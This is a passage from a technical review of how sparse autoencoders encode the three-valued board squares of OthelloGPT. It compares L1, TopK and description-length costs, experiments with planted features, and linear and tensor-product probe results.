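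The two-axis encoding is an extreme case of feature absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* uses small artificial datasets to show that when two properties occur together, the latent for one can stop firing, and the other latent's direction can come to include its direction. In Othello, a square with a disc of either colour is always occupied, so the colour latents can absorb the "occupied" direction without losing any information.

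In an autoencoder with signed latents, one latent for the colour axis replaces two ordinary ones, but this does not reduce the L1 penalty. The gate penalty that Wieciech and colleagues use is zero for small values and then grows at the same rate in both directions. The signed latent can replace the direct latents for "mine" and "theirs" only if those two latents point in opposite directions from "empty". At any other angle, the autoencoder still needs two directions.

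### The TopK budget

TopK has no penalty on size. Its cost is that a latent takes up one of $k$ slots, which another latent could have used to reduce the error. Take the yes/no variable again. With the best bias and no latent, its average squared error is $p(1-p)a^2$. A latent removes all of this error and uses $p$ slots per position on average, so the reduction in error per slot is

$$\frac{p(1-p)a^2}{p}=(1-p)\,a^2 .$$

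This comes to $0.73a^2$ for a latent that is on 27% of the time, $0.53a^2$ at 47%, $0.47a^2$ at 53% and $0.10a^2$ at 90%. TopK therefore favours the rarer polarity, as L1 does. But the distance is now squared, so a frequent property with a large effect can get a slot ahead of a rare one with a small effect.

With three square values, the number of TopK slots used for exact reconstruction is L0, so taking the most frequent value as the reference uses the fewest slots, whatever the shape of the triangle. If the two colours are equally common, "empty" is therefore the best reference when the square is empty more than a third of the time. L1 has the same threshold when the angle at the "empty" vertex is 120°, but a higher one at smaller angles. In an equilateral triangle, a square that is empty 40% of the time gets two latents under TopK (mine and theirs) and three under L1.

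This argument treats the budget as an average, but TopK applies it at every position. If $k=34$, the average number of discs, and each disc has one latent, then 29 of the 34 slots are spare after the first move. After move 59, there are 29 more discs than slots. Over all 59 positions, 435 of 2,006 discs, or about 22%, have no slot, even though $k$ equals the average number of discs. With $k=50$, the share falls to about 5%.

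In discussing their method's limitations, Gao and colleagues say that forcing every token to use exactly $k$ latents is probably not the best choice and that constraining the average would be better. BatchTopK constrains the average across a batch, so if each batch mixes early and late positions, late positions can use the latents that early ones do not need. In the language-model autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the inputs with very few active latents were mainly start-of-text markers, which come before there is any content to represent. Early Othello positions are a milder case, since they need fewer latents than late ones.

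An autoencoder with a fixed $k$ can also keep the number of active latents steadier by using different reference values for different squares. If the reference is "mine" on the four centre squares and the 12 around them, and "empty" on the other 48, then 15 latents are on after the first move instead of five, because 11 of the squares around the centre are still empty. After move 59, about 55 are on instead of 63, because about half of the discs on the inner 16 squares are "mine". This narrows the range at both ends, so a fixed $k$ is an extra reason to use a colour as the reference on squares that fill early.

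If $k$ is 64 or more, even the full one-hot encoding always fits, so a reference value helps only by freeing slots for other information, such as which moves are legal. At still larger $k$, the preference for rare latents may disappear. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw some autoencoders begin to rely on many dense latents at around $k=256$, and especially at 512. At that point, learning the directions with the most variation may be enough, whether or not they are sparse.

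### Without a decoder bias

Neither the L1 penalty nor the TopK limit counts the decoder bias, so the bias can supply a reference value without any latent firing. Without a decoder bias, latents have to supply the whole reconstruction. An "occupied" latent that subtracts the "empty" contribution is then useless unless another latent has added that contribution. The encoder bias, $b_e$, can't replace the decoder bias because it only affects how strongly latents fire.

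An autoencoder can replace the missing constant with a latent that fires at every position. Suppose each square's three contributions are perpendicular and have length 1. The table compares the L1 penalty and the number of active latents for the whole board, averaged over a game.

| Decoder bias | Latents | Mean L0 | Mean L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents an empty board | Mine and theirs | 34 | 48.1 |
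| None | Empty, mine and theirs | 64 | 64 |
| None | Mine and theirs, plus one that is always on | 35 | 56.1 |

The constant latent points along the sum of all 64 "empty" contributions. This sum has a length of only $\sqrt{64}=8$, so the latent's L1 penalty is smaller than it may seem, but still far from zero. If training does not find this latent, the autoencoder uses a separate latent for every empty square.

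Subtracting the average activation vector from the data in advance is not a full substitute either, because it is equivalent to fixing the bias at the mean, where each of a square's three values still needs a latent.

### Merging two squares

A latent that covers several squares can incur a smaller L1 penalty and use fewer TopK slots than a separate latent for each square. Suppose two squares have perpendicular "mine" contributions of length $a$. When both are on, two separate latents have activations that sum to $2a$ and use two slots. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions covers both with an activation of $\sqrt2\,a\approx1.41a$ and uses one slot.

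The squares need not always share a value for this to pay. Keep a separate latent for each case in which only one square is "mine", and add a third for the case in which both are. Let each square be "mine" at a share $p$ of positions, and let $c$ be the probability that the second square is "mine" given that the first one is. Separate latents cost $2pa$ on average. The merged latent saves $(2-\sqrt2)a$ at a share $pc$ of positions, so the relative savings are

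$$\text{L1: } \frac{(2-\sqrt2)\,pc\,a}{2pa}\approx 0.29\,c,\qquad \text{slots: } \frac{pc}{2p}=0.5\,c .$$

If the squares are independent, $c$ is about 0.27, and merging saves 8% of the L1 penalty and 13% of the TopK slots. If they agree 80% of the time, merging saves 23% of the penalty and 40% of the slots. Both training methods therefore encourage merging even when the squares are uncorrelated, but the incentive is stronger when they are correlated, and stronger under TopK than under L1.

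A one-layer encoder can compute these latents. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two "mine" indicators, $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_1+M_2-1)$ is 1 only when both are on, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_1-M_2)$ is 1 only when the first is on and the second is off. Pairing each square with one fixed partner requires eight latents per pair, one for each combination of values other than both empty. That makes 256 for the whole board, well within the 4,096 or 8,192 that Karvonen and colleagues gave their autoencoders.

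Merging reduces the L1 penalty more for larger groups. A single latent for $r$ squares that always agree contributes $\sqrt r\,a$ instead of $ra$. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the group, so there are soon too few latents to represent them all. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found many latents that reliably indicate a configuration of several squares, such as a white pawn on one square and a white knight on another. Merging would produce such latents, but they could also arise because the chess network itself represents common configurations.

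### Predictions by square

The table below applies these results to the hypothetical board that fills ring by ring, with perpendicular occupancy and colour axes of length 1. These axes make the angle at "empty" 90°, so "empty" is the L1 reference when $p_E$ is at least 41.4%. Below that, the lowest possible L1 penalty is $p_E+\sqrt{1-2p_E}$.

| Squares | "Empty" is on at | L1 cost with "empty" as reference | Lowest L1 cost | Latents under L1 | Latents under TopK |
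|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring around the centre | 9.3% | 1.28 | 1.00 | Empty, mine and theirs | Empty and one colour |
| Next ring | 36.4% | 0.90 | 0.89 | Empty (weak), mine and theirs | Mine and theirs |
| Edge, including corners | 77.1% | 0.32 | 0.32 | Mine and theirs | Mine and theirs |

Squares that fill late should therefore have latents for "mine" and "theirs" but none for "empty". Squares that fill early should have an "empty" latent under both rules, although the rules differ on the colours. For the ring in between, the choice changes the L1 penalty by less than 2%, and the "empty" latent that reduces the penalty there is so short that any $\lambda$ above about 0.6 removes it. For each centre square, TopK needs only one latent, most likely "mine", with the slightly more common "theirs" as the reference. The L1 penalty is almost the same for that encoding as for a pair of opposite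 latents with the bias between them.

A square counts as late under L1 if it fills after about move 25 on average (move 28 if the triangle is equilateral), and under TopK if it fills after about move 21. The order in which squares fill is only partly predictable in real games, so squares near the centre are probably empty more than 9% of the time and edge squares less than 77%, which would weaken the contrast between them. If the order were completely random, every playable square would be empty half the time, and none should have an "empty" latent.

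### What could break the predictions

The shape of the triangle matters as much as the frequencies. If "empty" lies exactly halfway between mine and theirs, it is the best L1 reference for every square, including those next to the centre. A standard encoder also could not produce a latent that is active only for "empty", because each latent applies a ReLU to a weighted sum. The weighted sum at "empty" would be the average of its values at mine and theirs, so it could not be positive if both of those were zero or negative.

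Correlations between squares can also change which latents are worthwhile. If several squares tend to hold the same value, one latent may cover them all, and the autoencoder may then represent a square well without a latent for that square alone. Squares also tend to fill as the game goes on, so a single latent that tracks the move number could supply an average pattern of empty and occupied squares, and the other latents would only have to encode the exceptions. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents always tracked position in the text. One fired more towards the end and was active about 40% of the time, and the other fired more towards the beginning and was active about 35%.

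The gain from merging the contributions of different squares depends on the angle between them. If two contributions have length $a$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $q$, the merged latent's activation is $a\sqrt{2+2q}$. This is $a$ when $q=-0.5$ but $1.73a$ when $q=0.5$, which is close to the total of $2a$ for separate latents. Contributions that aren't perpendicular also cause interference, because a latent for one square responds slightly to others. Wright and Sharkey expect such noise to lower activations most for rare latents, which would work against the advantage that rare latents have under L1.

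An encoder also has to find the right activations in a single pass, without comparing alternatives. Finding the best sparse description may require comparing them, for instance when several merged latents could cover the same disc. The gap between the best description and the one an encoder produces is called the amortisation gap, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) argues that it provably exists for sparse autoencoders. Training can also get stuck in poor solutions. This happened in Karvonen and colleagues' early experiments with low exponents, so they start with an exponent of 1.

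Some latents may not correspond to any square value. Among the densest latents in GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues often found pairs with almost exactly opposite directions. The less frequent latent in each pair never seemed to have a clear meaning, and they suspect that it only cancels accidental activations of the other. A pair of opposite latents on an Othello square could arise the same way, so opposite directions alone do not show that one latent represents "mine" and the other "theirs".

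## Experiments with planted features and findings in language models

The predictions for Othello assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Researchers can check this assumption on artificial activation vectors, where they know the correct directions because they planted them. So far they have used such data mainly to study merged latents and the choice of $k$.

### Two planted axes

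In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) planted four features in two sets. Each input contained one feature from the first set, $x_1$ or $x_2$, and one from the second, $y_1$ or $y_2$, with sizes drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each of the four combinations occurred in 25% of inputs, so each feature occurred in 50%. A small network compressed each input to two numbers and placed the two features of each set at opposite ends of an axis. The data resemble two Othello squares that are always occupied, each by "mine" or "theirs", except that a disc's contribution does not normally vary at random in size.

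The team trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on these two numbers. In one version, both features in an input had the same size. Most of the learned directions were diagonals that stood for a combination, such as $x_2$ with $y_1$, and only one of five training runs found any planted direction. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty did not fix this. The team was surprised that the autoencoders found the diagonals even more cleanly when the two sizes were independent.

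The L1 penalty explains both results. The penalty for exactly reconstructing an input at $(x,y)$ in the plane is $|x|+|y|$ with the planted directions and $\sqrt2\,\max(|x|,|y|)$ with the diagonals. The table gives the averages, which are derived here and do not come from the post.

| Inputs | L1 cost, planted directions | L1 cost, diagonals | Active latents, planted directions | Active latents, diagonals |
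|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features of equal size | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Two features of independent sizes | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Only one feature in 75% of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

In the second row, the diagonals have no advantage in L0, so the small difference in L1 is the only reason to prefer them.

In the variant in the third row, most inputs contained just one feature and the sizes were independent. The planted directions now have the lower L1 penalty and the lower L0. Anders and colleagues' autoencoders found them more often, but not reliably, even in the best of several runs. The penalty cannot explain those failures, so training probably got stuck. The experiment supports the prediction that L1 encourages merging, but it also shows that an autoencoder can miss the solution with the lower penalty even in two dimensions.

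The team also tried penalizing latents whose directions were not perpendicular. This did not help, because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four planted directions. In some runs it made the results worse because two latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there, since moving apart would have first increased the penalty.

The experiment is also a weak test of polarity because the feature sizes are random. An absent feature always contributes zero, while a present one can contribute any amount up to 1. A latent with the opposite polarity would have to be on for almost every input, however common the feature was. In Othello, a latent can represent either "empty" or "occupied" only because each has a roughly fixed effect.

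### Too few or too many active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied what happens when an autoencoder's L0 differs from the number of planted features that are active. Its smallest test had five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were otherwise uncorrelated.

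A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. A firing frequency of 40%, which is between the board-wide averages for "mine" (27%) and "empty" (47%), therefore does not by itself prevent correct learning. With an L0 of 1.8, the other four latents each acquired a component of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. This component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when there was no correlation.

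A worked example from their proof shows why mixing features in one latent can lower the error. Suppose one feature is on by itself in 40% of inputs and together with a second feature in another 40%, and only one latent may be active per input. If each latent matches one feature exactly, the autoencoder loses the second feature whenever both are on, and the average squared error is 0.4. Mixing the first and second features 60 to 40 in the first latent lowers the error to 0.154.

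The proof assumes an autoencoder without biases, and it predicts mixing whenever the budget is too small to include a feature that is on together with another, whether or not the two are correlated. In the experiments, however, the correlation determined whether mixing occurred and in which direction. The decoder bias is a likely reason, because it can supply the average contribution of the omitted features, so the other latents need to correct only for departures from that average.

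This would matter for Othello, because "mine" and "theirs" can never both be on for the same square. If each is on 26.6% of the time, their correlation is −0.36, close to the negative value in the experiment. With too small a budget, the latent for "mine" should then include a negative amount of "theirs", and the reverse. The two directions would move apart and start to look like the two ends of a colour axis, even if the autoencoder would have kept them separate with a larger $k$. (This is an inference from the experiment, which did not include features that exclude each other completely.)

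A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again learned them all. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, all of them mixed features. The trained autoencoder at that L0 had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct directions, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have favored the incorrect one.

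The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the right features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

The correct L0 for planted features is the number that are active, but for an Othello board that number depends on the encoding. An autoencoder with an L0 of 40 would have more active latents than it needs if "empty" is the reference value, which gives a mean L0 of 34, and too few if there is no reference value, which gives 64. Even with "empty" as the reference, a fixed $k$ of 34 gives late positions too few active latents, which is the condition that leads to mixing in the proof.

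### Opposite pairs of dense latents

Researchers have no list of correct directions to check a language model's against, but they can study what autoencoders learn from properties that are often present. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines dense latents, defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. By that definition, latents for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" on an average Othello square are all dense.

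To test whether dense latents come from the data or from training, researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect, and neither did longer training. The dense latents must therefore come from something in the activations.

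Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their decoder weights. Each latent's score was its highest product. A score near 1 meant that both sets of weights were almost exactly opposite. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in autoencoders trained with TopK.

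Non-negative latents can describe a two-sided axis either with such a pair or with a single latent and the bias moved to one end. For an Othello colour axis with "empty" in the middle, the pair averages 0.53 active latents per square and an L1 penalty of 0.53, in units of the distance from "empty" to either colour. The single latent would be active for 73% of positions, with an average penalty of 1.00. Both sparsity rules therefore favour the pair on an average square.

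Some pairs in Gemma seem to track a single quantity. The combined activation of one pair correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Gao and colleagues suspected that the opposite pairs they saw in GPT-2 small consisted of a latent and its correction, but this result is evidence that not every opposite pair works that way. The two latents in a pair do not always have fixed opposite meanings, however. In one text, one latent of a pair responded to facts about a casino and the other to its search for a buyer, while in another text the same pair responded to healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they warn that dense latents can together span the right directions without any single latent aligning with one of those directions.

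The shape of the triangle made by the three square values determines whether "mine" and "theirs" form an opposite pair. If "empty" is the reference value, the cosine between the decoder directions for the two colours is 0.5 in an equilateral triangle, 0 when the angle at "empty" is 90°, and −1 only when "empty" lies halfway between the colours. An autoencoder could therefore have one latent for each colour without showing the opposite pairs that are so common in Gemma.

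Sun and colleagues also found a group of very dense latents that point along the decoder bias. These latents may adjust how much of that constant vector is added for each token. If so, the bias alone does not always set the reference point.

### Latents with a sign

AbsTopK, a method by Zhu and colleagues, can replace a pair of opposite latents with one latent that takes positive and negative values. They argue that the sign is part of the meaning. For example, it can determine whether "king" or "queen" fits a sentence about a monarch. On tasks that involve detecting or changing a particular concept, they report that AbsTopK matches or outperforms a method that needs labelled examples to compute the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

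Later evidence is less favourable to signed latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that moving from TopK to AbsTopK reduced reconstruction error by around 30–40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from both real models tested. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. The advantage of signed latents is therefore clearest where researchers have planted two-sided axes, and it may not carry over to a trained network.

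Signed latents would save one latent per square if OthelloGPT keeps colour on such an axis. The choice of a reference value would remain, because a latent must be active for every square value that the bias does not represent.

### Categories as simplices

The values of a three-valued variable can form a triangle instead of lying along a line. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent a categorical concept as a simplex, a shape with one corner for each value. Two values give a line segment, three a triangle, and four a tetrahedron. The triangle of Othello square values used to derive the L1 penalty is one such simplex.

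Their account also covers hierarchies, in which a specific concept belongs to a broader one. In Othello, "mine" and "theirs" are both kinds of "occupied". If the hierarchy makes the colour axis perpendicular to the occupancy axis, which encoding has the lower L1 penalty still depends on the lengths of the axes, because they determine the angle between the two colours as seen from "empty". When the colour axis is half as long as the occupancy axis, the angle is 53°, and the L1 penalty is lower with "empty" as the reference value only on squares that are empty at least 47% of the time. When the colour axis is twice as long, the angle is 127° and the threshold falls to 31%. These figures follow from the formula for the L1 threshold derived earlier.

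The evidence from language models may not transfer directly either. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues found their geometry in the unembedding layer, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, and that their method handles only single-token concepts. The autoencoders Karvonen and colleagues trained on OthelloGPT instead reconstruct activations from an intermediate layer.

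*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) agrees that the hierarchical geometry is real, but finds that it can arise from how often words appear near one another, without exactly perpendicular directions. The directions of greatest variation separate broad categories, and those with less variation separate finer ones. Training data statistics may therefore help determine the shape of a triangle as well as the frequencies of its corners.

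### Description length as an alternative cost

A latent that is off adds nothing to L0 or L1. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, instead measure the number of bits needed to send the latents' activations to someone who already has the decoder. They use this description length to choose among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, not as a training loss.

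An ideal code for a yes/no variable that is on in a fraction $p$ of positions needs on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves this unchanged, so it makes no difference which state counts as "on". "Empty" and "occupied" both need 0.997 bits on an average square, although their L1 penalties are $0.47a$ and $0.53a$. For all three square values, at 46.9%, 26.6% and 26.6%, the entropy is

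$$0.469\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.469}+2\times0.266\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.266}\approx1.53\text{ bits.}$$

This is the least that any code can use on average for a single square, whatever the encoding.

An autoencoder's latents do not automatically reach this minimum. Ayonrinde and colleagues want each latent to be understandable without reference to the others, so they count the bits for each one separately and add them up. This total ignores that a square cannot be both "mine" and "theirs". The table applies their method to one average square.

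| Latents for the square | Mean L0 | Bits if each latent is coded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mine and theirs | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| Empty and mine | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| Occupied and mine | 0.80 | 1.83 |
| Empty, mine and theirs | 1.00 | 2.67 |

Separate coding thus again favors "empty" as the reference value, even though flipping a latent's polarity does not change the number of bits needed to code it. This agrees with L0 because, with three exclusive values, leaving out the most common one always saves the most bits. If its frequency is at most one half, it has the highest $H(p)$ of the three. If its frequency is above one half, its $H(p)$ equals that of the other two values combined into a single yes/no variable, which is more than either has alone.

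A code can avoid the extra bits by sending the latents in order and skipping any whose values the earlier ones determine. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' example, the code sends "bird" only if "animal" is on. In Othello, it would first send whether the square is occupied, which takes 0.997 bits, and then the colour if there is one, which takes one bit in 53% of cases. The total is again 1.53 bits. The encoding with "occupied" and "mine" can therefore be as short as any other, even though its L0 is higher than that of "mine" and "theirs".

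Description length and L0 can also rank merged latents differently. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare separate latents for two yes/no properties with the merged arrangement of three latents, and find that merging lowers L0 but does not always save bits. For two independent squares that are each "mine" 26.6% of the time, merging lowers L0 from 0.53 to 0.46 but raises the description length from 1.67 to 1.79 bits. By this calculation, merging shortens the description only if the second square is "mine" in more than about 53% of the positions where the first one is. Ranking by description length would therefore keep merged latents for strongly related squares and reject many that L1 and TopK encourage.

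Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the approach on images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same error, those with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits, and those with a high L0 had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose latents resembled pen strokes.

The number of bits does not depend on polarity if the code is ideal, but it can otherwise. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a rough upper limit, $L_0(B+\log_2 D)$, where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation and $D$ is the number of latents. This limit is proportional to L0, so anyone who uses it as the measure of description length is again assigning zero bits to latents that are off.

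### The missing test

None of these experiments directly tests which square value an autoencoder would use as its reference. The closest is the variant by Anders and colleagues in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. Each set then had three states, with one feature present in 31% of inputs, the other in 31% and neither in 38%. But "neither" always lay halfway between the other two states, so L1 favours it as the reference however often it occurs. Feature sizes also varied at random, and the post does not report the learned bias.

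A direct test would plant a variable with three mutually exclusive values, whose fixed-size contributions lie at the corners of a triangle. Several independent copies in perpendicular planes would represent different squares. The experimenter would vary the frequency of "empty" from, say, 10% to 90% and train one set of autoencoders with a small L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK. The L0 for BatchTopK would have to match that of the encoding with the fewest active latents, because a smaller L0 would cause mixing and a larger one would allow encodings without a reference value.

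The experiment would mainly measure where the bias ends up in each triangle. For example, in an equilateral triangle with "empty" at 40%, the bias should settle at the "empty" corner under BatchTopK but not under L1. Repeating the test with other angles would check whether the L1 threshold moves as the formula predicts while the BatchTopK threshold stays the same. Starting the bias at different corners would show whether the result depends on the training loss or only on the starting point.

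## What probes show about the model's own coordinates

The encoding with the lowest L1 penalty depends on where OthelloGPT places the three values of a square in its activation space, especially the angle between "mine" and "theirs" measured from "empty". The calculations so far have assumed this geometry. Most of the evidence about the actual geometry comes from supervised probes, which show how the network labels colour and which part of the activation vector holds a square's value, but provide much less information about distances and angles.

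### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues first probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*), while probes with a hidden layer had error rates of only 1.7% to 4.6% in the deeper layers. This difference made it look as if the network stored the board non-linearly.

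Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe and changed the labels. Accuracy never rose above 75.0% with the labels black, white and empty, but it rose from 90.9% in the first layer to a peak of 99.6% with mine, theirs and empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a separate 8-layer network and found almost the same pattern. Accuracy was about 75% at every layer with black, white and empty, and rose from 90.8% to 99.5% with mine, theirs and empty.

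Counting squares can explain the 75% figure. "Empty" means the same under both labellings, so a probe can identify every empty square and fail only on colour. Empty squares make up 46.9% of the board on average, so a probe that identified them all and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on 73.4% of squares. It could do slightly better by using the turn, because the player who has just moved usually owns more of the discs. If that player owns 54% of them, as in the sample of positions described earlier, assigning every disc to that player gives 75.6%. So the black/white probes may have decoded little more than which squares were occupied and whose turn it was.

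The colour of an individual disc is missing because it depends on two things at once. Let $s$ be $+1$ for mine, $-1$ for theirs and 0 for empty, and let $\tau$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. Absolute colour is then

$$c = s\,\tau ,$$

which is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Black and white discs are each "mine" about half of the time, so they have nearly the same average position along the mine/theirs axis, and knowing $\tau$ as well does not help a linear probe, because a weighted sum of $s$ and $\tau$ cannot reproduce their product. No single direction has to carry absolute colour, even though the activation vector contains everything needed to work it out.

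One hidden layer is enough to combine the two. The sum

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+\tau)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-\tau)$$

is 2 for a black disc, 1 for an empty square and 0 for a white disc. This explains how Li and colleagues' non-linear probes could succeed on a network that stores colour linearly under another name.

Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for a legal move refer only to one's own discs and the opponent's. A network that uses these labels instead of black and white can apply the same computation on every turn, rather than needing a separate version for each color. The blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives a similar reason, that the network plays both sides. Both teams also found attention heads that fit this explanation, some attending only to moves by the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's.

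### What "two-dimensional" means

A three-way linear probe has three rows of weights per square, $w_E$, $w_M$ and $w_T$, but its predictions depend only on the differences between the three scores. Two of the weight differences, such as $w_M-w_E$ and $w_T-w_E$, determine the third, so the probe's predictions for a square depend on at most two dimensions of the activation vector, however the network encodes that square.

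Singh and colleagues tested whether the same information is also available elsewhere. They trained a probe for each square on the residual stream at the end of layer 5 (the sixth layer, since they count from zero), and the probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. They then removed the part of the activations in the span of two difference directions and retrained the probes on the same games. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random.

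A probe's directions may not line up with the differences between the average activations for each square value. If they don't, removing those directions leaves some of the differences behind for a new probe to find. If a new probe finds nothing, the three averages must lie almost entirely in the first probe's plane, and so must the triangle that determines the L1 penalty.

The 33% is chance level if the three values count equally, but always guessing "empty" would be right on about 47% of squares. If 33% is a plain share of squares, the retrained probe had not learned which value was most common, and poor training could explain part of the drop. Nanda and colleagues' probes of an untrained network also scored only 34% to 37%, so scores this low may be normal when such probes find nothing useful.

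### Separate codes for squares and colours

An ordinary probe learns the directions for each square independently. Lee and colleagues asked whether the squares share a common structure, using a tensor product representation, an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in neural networks. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, each square value $c$ has a vector $f_c$, and the outer products of the matching pairs add up to a matrix that represents the whole board:

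$$B=\sum_s r_s f_{c(s)}^{\top}.$$

Their probe learns the vectors $r_s$ and $f_c$, along with a linear map that turns the 512 activations into $B$. It scores each possible value of a square as

$$\ell_{s,c}=r_s^{\top}B\,f_c .$$

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for square values, the tensor product probe was 99% accurate. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary linear probe. Lee and colleagues also compressed the ordinary probe using singular value decomposition, keeping only its most important directions. With 80 directions, the compressed probe had about as many parameters as the tensor product probe but was 85% accurate. It took 120 directions to reach 99%, which is close to the 124 one would expect if each playable square took two dimensions and each centre square took one.

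Lee and colleagues found that the vectors $f_c$ need at least two dimensions, which follows from how the probe computes its scores. With one dimension, each $f_c$ is a single number, and the score for each value is that number times a common factor. The highest score always goes to the largest or smallest of the three numbers, so the probe can never predict the value in the middle. The probe would therefore need two dimensions even if OthelloGPT placed "empty" exactly halfway along a straight line from "mine" to "theirs".

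Interventions provide better evidence that "mine", "empty" and "theirs" do not lie on a straight line. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's activations by adding a multiple of a probe direction at every layer, then checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.73 to 0.02. If "empty" lay halfway between the two colours, erasing one of the player's own discs would require a push towards "theirs" and erasing an opponent's disc would require the opposite push, so one direction could not do both. The result therefore suggests that discs of either colour differ from an empty square in a shared way. This agrees with the first-layer heads, which write "played" nearly opposite to "empty".

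Lee and colleagues ran similar tests on 1,000 held-out positions. They replaced one square's outer product in $B$ with the product for another value, and mapped the change back to the 512-dimensional activation space. Errors fell to nearly zero, even when they changed several squares at once, so the network uses the information in these planes to choose moves. But they scaled every intervention vector to unit length and searched for the best multiplier, between 0.25 and 2.5, for each test case. The results therefore do not measure how far apart the three square values are in normal activations.

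High probe accuracy alone does not show that the network uses the information. In Hazineh and colleagues' 8-layer network, single-layer interventions worked mostly in the middle layers and had no visible effect in the last two, even though probes there were about as accurate as in any other layer. In a one-layer network, a linear probe could recover much of the board, but interventions did not change the moves accordingly.

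### A plane without a preferred basis

Two kinds of change alter the three vectors $f_c$ but leave every prediction the same, so the vectors' principal components, occupancy first and colour second, may not give OthelloGPT's own coordinates.

In any softmax probe, adding the same vector $v$ to every row adds $v\cdot x$ to every score, so the probabilities do not change. For a probe with three perpendicular rows of equal length, the table shows how adding $v$ affects the angle between two of them.

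| Vector added to every row | Rows that are not zero | Angle between the "mine" and "theirs" rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 90° |
| Minus the average of the rows | 3 | 120° |
| Minus the "empty" row | 2 | 60° |

The last version treats "empty" as a reference value, which does not affect the probe's accuracy. Weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not improve the fit, tends to favour the second version. An angle near 120° may therefore come from the training method rather than from the network. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues subtract the average before comparing their probe's directions with those of an ordinary probe.

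The second change applies to tensor product probes. For any invertible $2\times2$ matrix $A$,

$$r_s^{\top}\,(BA^{-1})\,(Af_c)=r_s^{\top}B\,f_c ,$$

so the probe can stretch, shear or rotate the vectors for the square values as long as the map that produces $B$ makes up for it. Cao and colleagues saw this happen. When they retrained their probe from different random starting points, the angle between its vectors moved from 131.3° to 104.5° with no change in accuracy. They therefore plotted differences between scores instead. One axis was the score for "mine" minus the score for "theirs", and the other was the average of those two scores minus the score for "empty". These quantities stay the same under both kinds of change, but Cao and colleagues chose the axes, so the plot does not show that the network uses them.

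The order of the principal components is no more reliable, because a matrix $A$ that stretches the colour axis enough would make colour the first component without changing any prediction. If "mine" and "theirs" are equally far from "empty", the first component separates empty from occupied only when the angle at "empty" is below 60°. If this were the shape in activation space, L1 would favour "empty" as the reference value only on squares that are empty more than 46.4% of the time.

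One of Lee and colleagues' control experiments shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the shape of the encoding. They gave each of the 192 combinations of square and value its own random vector, and represented a board by adding up the 64 vectors that applied. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each square's three values formed a nearly equilateral triangle, with no built-in axis for occupancy or colour. A tensor product probe was again 99% accurate. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board this way.

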